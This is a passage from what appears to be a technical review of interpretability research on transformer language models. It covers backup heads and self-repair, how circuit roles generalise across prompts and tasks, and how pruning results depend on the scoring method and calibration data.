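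Their explanation is that a model contains several sub-circuits that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. If either of two heads can do a job, one fit may keep the first and close the second, while another fit does the reverse. Each head is then facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in the other. The groups of neurons were similarly interchangeable, since each could change the answer to a question about *The Lion King* or another subject.

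"At least once in ten" and "ten times out of ten" are extreme criteria, though, and would give very different figures even with only modest noise in the fitting. About a quarter of heads were facilitating in a typical syntax fit. If each fit had picked that quarter at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once and almost none every time. The real figures are less extreme, so heads do have some tendency to keep their role. It is harder to say how much of the remaining variation comes from alternative circuits and how much from the fitting procedure.

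A variant of the method looks for gates that preserve performance with one style of prompt and destroy it with another. In one test, the researchers fitted the gates on five other tasks and then asked the model to turn singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy was still 92% when the prompt contained ten examples, but fell from 98% to zero when it contained an instruction and a single example. In the opposite direction, gates meant to preserve instruction-following eliminated learning from examples but also cut accuracy on instructions to 21%.

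### Self-repair

Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a backup head B adds 2, but only when A is absent. Nothing else contributes. Ablating A lowers the logit from 3 to 2, a loss of 1, even though A was responsible for all 3. Ablating B changes nothing while A is present, but lowers the logit by 2 once A has been ablated. Ablating both lowers the logit by 3, three times the sum of the losses from ablating each alone.

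Ablating A can cause the same loss in another way. Suppose A still adds 3, but a later component C subtracts 2 whenever A is active. The logit is 1 with A and 0 without it.

| Components removed | Logit with backup B | Logit with eraser C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B or C | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A lowers the score by 1 in both columns, so it can't distinguish the backup from the eraser. Ablating the other component can, because removing the backup leaves the score unchanged while removing the eraser raises it.

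Researchers first noticed backup heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally favours the right name by 2.57 logits, and that ablating its three main Name Movers changes this by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Freezing the backups at their normal outputs after removing the main heads sharply reduces the preference for the right name, which confirms that the backups compensate by changing their outputs.

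Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model can reliably distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the example, ablating B has no effect, and neither would ablating a head that never does anything. They therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. B's effect grows from 0 to 2, while an irrelevant head's would stay at 0. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model.

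Backups also appear in models other than GPT-2 small and in tasks other than predicting names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalls facts. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output from other prompts, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer promoting that token. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network.

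One proposed explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop them. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation. They conjecture that components may occasionally break during training even without dropout, which would have a similar effect.

### What causes the repair

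Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text in models from several families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation, minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

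Part of the cause is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream tends to make the stream shorter, so LayerNorm scales up what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes it divides by before and after the ablation, and no later component reacts, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

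where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a token with a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and a stream that shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, without any other component taking over its job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

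Another cause is neurons that behave like the eraser C. A few of them often do much of the repair, but which ones do it varies from token to token. For one head in a small Pythia model, no last-layer neuron ranked among the ten that repaired most for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Labeling a particular neuron as that head's backup would therefore be misleading.

Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that models have this capacity because each layer refines a draft of the answer in the residual stream, though they describe this as speculative. Several heads might be able to do the same job, and a later one does it if the stream indicates that it still needs doing. This would explain backups without any special mechanism for coping with damage.

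A recent challenge to the idea of dormant backups comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Instead of switching components off, they varied their signal gradually. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the verdict, and moved these neurons' activations between their values for a true statement and for a matching false one. They then measured how much other units later in the network supported the verdict. For most of these, the contribution followed a straight line:

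$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the main neurons carry their normal signal, 0 when they are halfway between true and false and so carry no signal, and −1 when the signal is reversed. $\gamma$ and "own" are fixed for each unit, except that "own" differs somewhat between true and false statements. If $\gamma$ is −1.5 and "own" is 0.5, the unit contributes −1 in the normal model, +0.5 when the signal is gone and +2 when it is reversed. The unit switches from opposing the answer to supporting it, even though it responds to the main neurons by the same rule throughout.

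The backup B in the example also fits this equation, with "own" equal to 2 and $\gamma$ equal to −2. It contributes nothing when A is at full strength and 2 when A's signal is gone. An all-or-nothing ablation of A would give the same result whether B switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the loss of A's signal.

Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than in the earlier study, though the task and measure were different. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that write words related to truth or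 falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. A linear fit also doesn't rule out a gentle curve over the range of signal strengths tested.

Layers also react to one another without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing that output sometimes made the next layer write in its direction instead. This resembles self-repair but can't fully explain it, because GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, is one of the two families without the pattern.

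## Does a role found on one set of prompts hold on others?

Researchers usually assign a component a role after studying it on one kind of prompt. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test of how widely such roles hold, because other researchers have since tried the circuit on new prompts and checked whether another task uses the same heads.

Wang and colleagues identified the circuit using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used 15 templates, with the names in either order, and filled in random names, places and objects. In every sentence, one name appeared twice and the other once. The model scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56 logits.

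To find the heads, they worked backwards from the answer with path patching. This is a form of activation patching that changes only what one head passes to a chosen later component, while the other heads keep their original outputs. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Behaviour on these sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it |
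| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from John |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous Token | 2 | Attend from the word after the first "John" back to "John" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Contribute more when the Name Movers are ablated |

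Some of these labels also have support from outside the task. On random tokens, the two Previous Token heads attended mainly one step back, two of the Induction heads passed the usual test for induction, and two of the Duplicate Token heads attended strongly to earlier occurrences. Unusually, though, the Induction heads' output in this circuit mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the word that followed it. The eight Backup heads vary in behavior, with only four closely resembling Name Movers and one mostly copying "John".

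The S-Inhibition label rests entirely on sentences of this format. To find out what these heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, the preference for Mary fell from 3.55 to 2.45 logits. When it kept John as the repeated name but swapped the first two names, the preference reversed to −0.99. Across six such combinations, the logit difference was roughly

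$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is right, unrelated or reversed. The heads therefore mostly convey where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

### When both names are repeated

The circuit is supposed to find the names, discard any that are repeated and output the one that remains. This procedure gives no answer if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues found that adding a sentence with a second "Mary" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence contained a third "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

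They did not test the circuit itself on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on similar prompts, which say that Mary was happy before they say that John gives the drink, and on prompts that mention Mary three times. The table shows the average preference for Mary, in logits.

| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
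|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still does fairly well with two mentions, since a difference of 2.12 logits makes Mary about eight times as likely as John. Surprisingly, the circuit alone prefers Mary more strongly than the whole model does, and with three mentions its preference is 2.6 times as large as the model's. The circuit is meant to explain what the model does, so this mismatch means the explanation fails here.

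This happens because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing every signal outside it with an average. The original circuit has a path to the Duplicate Token heads only from the second "John", so the isolated circuit receives no information that Mary is also repeated, and it always suppresses John. In the whole model, one of the S-Inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". The problem did not appear on the original prompts because they repeated only John.

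Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. Each extra mention of Mary required ten more connections, so the original 110 make up 92% of the circuit for two mentions and 85% for three. The heads do much the same thing as before, but now to both names. The signal from the second "Mary" steers the Name Movers away from the right answer, which explains why the model does worse. Nainani and colleagues rename the S-Inhibition heads "Inhibition heads" because they can suppress either name.

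So the function carried over to the new prompts, but the original label was too narrow and the effect on the answer was no longer always helpful. The new circuits are still incomplete because they recover only a little over three quarters of the model's preference. It is also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when Mary comes first, and one of the Previous Token heads attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first, which is unexpected for a head with that label.

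A component can keep its role across prompts while carrying different information. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt in three models. The circuits fell into families that depended on the prompt's template. A Name Mover could receive quite different internal signals on different templates and still move the name.

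### The same heads in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the indirect-object heads in a task about coloured objects. For example, given a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, the model has to name the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small does poorly at this, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has a similar indirect-object circuit.

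When each circuit was built from the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage, 32 heads were in at least one of the two circuits, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Many of the same heads copied the answer in both tasks, whether it was a name or a colour. The main difference was how the model selects what to copy. In the indirect-object task, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads' attention away from the wrong name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads instead pass on which object the question is about. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads had no effect on average.

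The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one, and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and copying works in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it well in the colour task.

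The 78% overlap is probably higher than it would be for two arbitrary tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose two that they expected to involve picking an item from the context and copying it. They note that a published circuit for a different task, completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year, has essentially no overlap with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Different circuits, same computation

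Overlap figures also depend on how researchers search for a circuit and what they count. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four.

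They searched for circuits with an automated method called ACDC. It goes through the model's connections and removes each one if replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt hardly changes the prediction. In this case, corrupting a prompt meant replacing the repeated words with random ones. Three searches for each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models, produced 75 circuits. To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

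$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and only 27% of connections appeared in all five conditions. Two circuits from the same band had an overlap of just 0.39, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample of prompts, rather than from the model copying rare and common words differently.

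The circuits also did nearly the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added back the extra ones from a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This core contains most of the induction heads, including all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern in the largest model.

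One explanation is that the model has several routes that can do the same job. ACDC removes connections one by one, and small differences between prompts can determine which route it keeps.

The answer also depends on which signals researchers preserve when they test a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, but only one of these connections is in the circuit. A strict test gives the original signal to that component alone. A looser and more common test gives it to all three because the head is in the circuit. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions reach about 12% accuracy on the strict test and 97% on the looser one. Judged by the looser test, a small common circuit would appear to do the whole task, even though most of the performance comes from connections outside it.

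To check that their method could detect a difference if there were one, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The extra connections from one rule's circuit did not help on the other rule. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clear.

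The evidence covers a narrow change, since copying requires the same steps whatever the words are. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, gave similar results for transfer between bands. But not every circuit transferred well as a whole. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92% right on more common ones, but those found on common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. Keeping only a circuit found on common words would therefore reduce accuracy on rare ones, even if the full model uses one mechanism for both.

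### Context-sensitive and task-critical heads

A head may or may not matter to the answer, whether its output changes a lot between prompts or stays the same. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, call a head context-sensitive if its activations differ between a prompt and a corrupted version that lacks the information the task depends on, and task-critical if the model needs the head to do the task well.

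To find context-sensitive heads, they adapted a pruning method called FLAP, which scores heads from their weights and activations. Their version uses the difference between the activations on the two prompts:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is a weight and $X$ is the activation it multiplies. A head whose activations are identical on both prompts scores zero, even if those activations are large.

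The choice of score can make a big difference. On the indirect-object task in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ordinary score kept 195 heads, which restored only 9% of the model's preference for the right name. The contrastive score kept 219 heads, which restored 71%. But some heads matter even though their activations change little. In GPT-2 small, Andersen and colleagues used path patching to find five heads that complete "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "she". The ordinary score kept three of these heads, the contrastive score kept four, and the two selections together contained all five.

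These results probably understate how much models rely on context-insensitive heads. Andersen and colleagues test a selection of heads by setting all the others to their activations on the corrupted prompt. This barely changes a head that behaves the same way on both prompts, so leaving that head out of the selection has little effect on the result. The same was true of the neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities.

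Whether a head appears context-sensitive also depends on which two prompts are compared. A head that detects only whether a word is a name would look insensitive if the corrupted prompt replaced "John" with "Alex", but sensitive if it replaced "John" with "table".

### Moving a role to a new prompt

If a head makes the model add, then moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add there too. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether heads that pass three more common tests also pass this one. Quirke used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times.

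The table shows the results of the four tests for time arithmetic in Qwen, which seemed a promising case. The ablation result is for a group of five heads, and the last two rows are for the most important head in that group.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set the heads' outputs to zero | The right answer's log-probability falls by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of prompt |
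| Readable information | Train a simple classifier to identify the kind of prompt from the heads' outputs | 77–91% accuracy across the kinds of prompt in Qwen |
| Restoration | Ablate the head, then restore its output on the prompt's tokens | Repairs 82% of the damage |
| Transfer | Move the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition answer's log-probability rises by 1.21 |

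A control shows that the last result is not the success it appears to be. When both prompts required the same operation in different forms, leaving no new operation to transfer, the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.34. Incorrect and even impossible answers rose as well. The head was evidently passing on a broad mixture of information about the source prompt. This is not very surprising for a head in the first layer, which receives only the token embeddings and no results from earlier computation.

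Distinguishing an operation from an answer requires other controls. Suppose one prompt asks for the largest of 3, 5 and 8, and another asks for the smallest. If patching from the first to the second makes "8" more likely, the head may have passed on either "largest" or just "8". Quirke therefore also patches from prompts where the answer is the same but the operation is different. If the probability of "8" rises just as much, the patch has moved the answer and not the operation. A random change of the same size tests whether any disturbance would have a similar effect. Quirke also requires the model's most likely answer to change, because a small rise in probability shows only that the head has some influence.

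Ablation identified a group of heads that mattered selectively in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, including a set of factual questions. Quirke reports eight examples, some single heads and some groups of five, that also contained readable information and repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored on the prompt. These eight passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth, the transfer test. In five, the source answer's log-probability fell or hardly changed, and in the other three, the controls changed it about as much as the real transfer did.

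These models may still have heads with a transferable role. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The method did work in Qwen when the new prompt didn't specify the task. Adding a known function vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In small transformers trained to add and subtract, a transferred signal overrode the prompt's instruction in one of three training runs, but the other two had no strong signal to transfer. The test may therefore miss roles that are real but too weak, or spread over too many components, to override an explicit instruction.

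A head can also have a stable role that this test isn't designed to find. Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-Inhibition heads successfully transferred the position of a name from one prompt to another. A head may reliably pass on a position, or keep information about the prompt available to later layers, without carrying a complete instruction such as "add".

### What a claim about a role must specify

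A claim about a component's role may hold for one prompt format and fail for another. The description "suppresses John" was accurate for the original indirect-object sentences, but "suppresses a repeated name" also covers sentences that repeat Mary.

A head can have a role by one measure and not by another. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* distinguishes three measures for a head that attends from a pronoun to the word it refers to: how much the head normally attends to that word, whether translation gets worse when that attention is forced down to 1%, and whether translation improves when it is forced up to 99%. A head's average attention did not necessarily correspond to its effect on performance.

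As with the toy head, the size of an effect depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the head's output. Wang and colleagues used averages from sentences with three different names. Averages from the task's own sentences, which all repeat a name, could have made the heads that detect the repetition seem less important than they are.

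## What is lost when the same components are pruned for every input?

Someone who prunes a model in the usual way draws up one list of components to remove and applies it to every future input. There are three steps:

1. Run the model on calibration data and score each component by how much it matters there.
2. Remove the components with the lowest scores.
3. Optionally, train the smaller model a little further so that the remaining components can adjust.

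The most direct score is the damage from ablating each component in turn, but a large model has thousands of attention heads, and each would need its own test run. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used a cheaper score that later studies of attention heads have adopted. They multiply each head's output by a gate $\xi_h$, which is normally 1 and removes the head when it is 0, and ask how sensitive the loss is to that gate:

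$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{head}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{head}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$, and the average is over the calibration data. One forward and one backward pass per input give the scores of all the heads. If the loss changed linearly as the gate closed, the slope would equal the change from removing the head. Real models can be far from linear. For example, a completely dormant backup head scores zero, even if removing it as well as the main head would raise the loss much more than removing the main head alone.

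The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling out. For the toy head that helped on one prompt and hurt on the other, the plain average is 0.20, while the average of the absolute values is 2.21. But a head that always makes the answer worse also scores as high as one that always helps by the same amount, so pruning keeps the harmful head too.

Averaging over prompts also hides components that matter a lot on only a few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing head A raises the loss by 0.01 on every prompt, while removing head B raises it by 5 on one prompt in a thousand and has no effect on the rest. An increase of 5 divides the probability of the right answer by about 150. The average increases are 0.01 for A and 0.005 for B, so B is pruned first. If the calibration data consist of 128 prompts, there is an 88% chance that removing B affects none of them, which would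 give B a score of zero. Measuring perplexity after pruning would not reveal the problem either, because removing B raises average perplexity by only about 0.5%.

### How many heads can go?

Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early Google model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. They removed self-attention heads from the translation model's encoder one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those 8 raised it.

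Michel and colleagues then removed heads in order of their scores, without retraining. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance noticeably suffered, but performance dropped sharply after that. The effects of removing a head on two test sets from different domains had a correlation of more than 0.5. They conclude that the most important heads are "universally" important, although both test sets posed the same task.

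Voita and colleagues removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They started from a trained translation model, gave each head a gate $g_h$, and continued training with a penalty for every gate likely to stay open:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The gates were random during training but ended up almost completely open or closed, so the researchers could delete the heads whose gates had closed. In an English–Russian model, they removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, they removed 44 of 48, which lowered it by 0.25. They kept the decoder's weights fixed in these experiments so that it could not compensate for the missing encoder heads.

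Pruning the whole English–Russian model from 144 heads to 36 lowered its score from 29.6 to 29.06. A model trained from the start with the same 36 heads scored 28.56. The extra heads therefore seem to help the model learn, even if it can do without most of them later.

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used the gradient score to rank the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters, separately for each of 14 tasks. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads. Because the removed heads differed between tasks, this is weaker evidence for fixed pruning than if they had removed the same heads for every task. When they used one ranking for all the tasks, and also removed 20% of the MLP layers, average accuracy without examples in the prompt fell by 5 percentage points.

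They also pruned heads for one task using the ranking from another. ReCoRD is a reading-comprehension task with long passages, while COPA and Winogrande test common sense on short ones. Without examples in the prompt, pruning half the heads by the ReCoRD ranking hardly affected performance on COPA or Winogrande, but pruning 70% sharply reduced it on both. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA, so pruning 70% by the ReCoRD ranking removes about 400 of the 1,382 heads that COPA's own ranking would have kept.

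The difference faded when the prompt contained five examples. A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks also worked nearly as well as a task's own ranking on MathQA, a set of math questions left out of the average. It worked less well on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. In this model, the choice of calibration task mattered little at 50% pruning but could matter a lot at 70%.

### Are the important heads the interpretable ones?

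Most of the heads that survived Voita and colleagues' pruning had recognisable functions. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT the same year and found that, on most of their tasks, the most important head in each layer tended not to be interpretable. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, conjecture that the results disagree because the studies defined importance differently. Kovaleva and colleagues, like Michel and colleagues, measured the damage from losing a head while the others stayed unchanged, whereas Voita and colleagues let the other heads adapt.

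The two definitions could give different results. Suppose one head adds a nearly constant vector that later layers rely on, and another tracks the object of each verb. Removing the head that adds the constant may do great damage at first, but a little retraining would adjust the later layers to work without it. Removing the head that tracks objects may do less damage at first, but retraining won't repair it if no other head can easily learn to find objects.

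The conjecture is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Voita's unpruned models, no head had adapted to the loss of another, yet most of the largest contributors were interpretable. Bansal and colleagues also held the other heads fixed, and found that the lowest-scoring heads in OPT-66B had little of the ability to match repeated text that defines induction heads. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and definitions of interpretability.

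Wen and colleagues consider importance with adaptation the more practical measure, since nobody trains a transformer to cope with the sudden loss of one head. But the surviving heads may change function as they adapt. Voita and colleagues found that as they removed more heads, some positional heads also began to track syntax. The surviving heads' functions are therefore not a reliable guide to their roles in the original model.

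### What the calibration text leaves out

A component that the calibration text never uses looks useless, so the choice of text can decide which abilities survive. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They used SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, to set half the model's weights to zero, and did not retrain it. SparseGPT removes individual weights rather than whole heads, but it also relies on calibration data to choose what to remove. Each calibration set had 128 sequences, and only their source changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

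| Calibration data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 93.0 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| C4, a collection of web text | 89.4 | 21.7 | 26.6 |
| Mathematics problems with published solutions | 90.8 | 31.3 | 24.4 |
| The model's own solutions | 91.6 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| Its own solutions, selected for difficulty and moderate length | 91.1 | 39.2 | 38.8 |

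The model pruned with web text as calibration data lost half its accuracy on AIME, falling from 43.8% to 21.7%, and scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. It lost only 3.6 points on GSM8K, so someone who ran only that test might well have been satisfied. AIME has only 60 problems, so differences of a few points there mean little, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to chance.

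Using published mathematical solutions as calibration text preserved more of the model's ability in mathematics than using web text, but slightly less of its ability in science. The model's own solutions preserved more of both, mainly because they included long reasoning before the answer. When Xiang and colleagues removed that reasoning from the calibration text, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 60.1% to 55.7%, about the same as with published solutions. Solutions written by a stronger model also worked less well than the model's own.

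Specialised calibration data are not always better. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) compared C4 with a set of mathematics problems as calibration data for pruning a mixture-of-experts model. The model pruned using C4 scored 61.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the model pruned using mathematics problems scored 58.5%. The latter scored higher on a mathematical benchmark, but only by 40.8% to 38.9%. Performance across languages also declined slightly more slowly with C4 as pruning became heavier.

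In both cases, the best general results came from text that resembled what the model had learned to produce. That is something like web text for an ordinary language model, and its own reasoning traces for a model that has learned to reason for thousands of tokens.

A benchmark may also fail to detect the damage from pruning. Both pruned mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the unpruned one, which got 56.3% on MMLU and 36.5% on the mathematical benchmark. Anyone who looked only at those scores would miss the decline in other languages.

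Some tasks are more sensitive than others to the choice of calibration data. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) averaged results over three pruning methods, at 25% and 50% sparsity. Accuracy on sentiment classification and some question answering varied a lot with the calibration data, while accuracy on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was fairly stable. Stable accuracy is only reassuring if the model was good at the task before pruning, because a model that scored at chance before will probably still do so afterwards.

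The length of the calibration text also matters in principle. The usual length is 2,048 tokens, though Xiang and colleagues used sequences of up to 16,384. A 2,048-token passage cannot show that a component is needed to retrieve something from 10,000 tokens earlier. Similarly, components that matter only when a user makes a harmful request are unlikely to score highly on ordinary web text.

Pruning the same heads for every input could also remove heads that a model needs only for some languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) switched off the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of Aya-23 8B, a model for 23 languages, one at a time, and tested it on the same 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected only the English answers, some only the Hindi answers, some both and some neither. With this many heads and only 500 questions,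 some would appear to be specific to one language by chance, so the study raises the possibility of language-specific heads but does not reliably identify them. Naufil points out that the heads that affected neither language might serve Japanese or another untested language, respond to rare patterns, or be backups. Someone who used only English and Hindi to decide what to prune could not tell these from heads that do nothing.

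### When removing a head helps

Pruning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for up to three heads whose removal would make a model better at a chosen task. They ablated each head separately on one set of examples, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of them. They then tested the best combination, unchanged, on new examples without retraining the model.

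Accuracy rose in all 12 pairings of three models, each with about three billion parameters, and four tasks. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Most of the others were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Some of these are too small to mean much individually. For example, SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on a programming benchmark is 8 more problems solved out of 500. But gains in all 12 pairings on new examples would be surprising if the effect were not real.

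The gradient score would not have found these heads, because it doesn't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones, whereas ablating each head and recording the sign of the change does. But pruning heads to improve one task could hurt others, because the heads presumably serve some purpose. Nguyen and colleagues measured each language model only on the task they were trying to improve. For other tasks, they offer only a proof about a much simpler model.

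The simple model has three attention heads and learns two tasks together. Both tasks have an input number $U$, which is either 1 or −1. The model should ignore $U$ on task A and multiply it by a number $a$ on task B, but it cannot distinguish the two tasks. The best compromise is to multiply $U$ by $a/2$ on both. If $a = 2$, the model's prediction is then off by 1 on each task, giving a squared error of 1.

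Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights leaves a single head handling $U$. The other two inputs, one useful for each task, are also handled by one head each. With probability 4/9, the head that handles $U$ handles neither of them. Removing that head then lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. The gain is smaller than the loss because the model was already at the best compromise between the two tasks.

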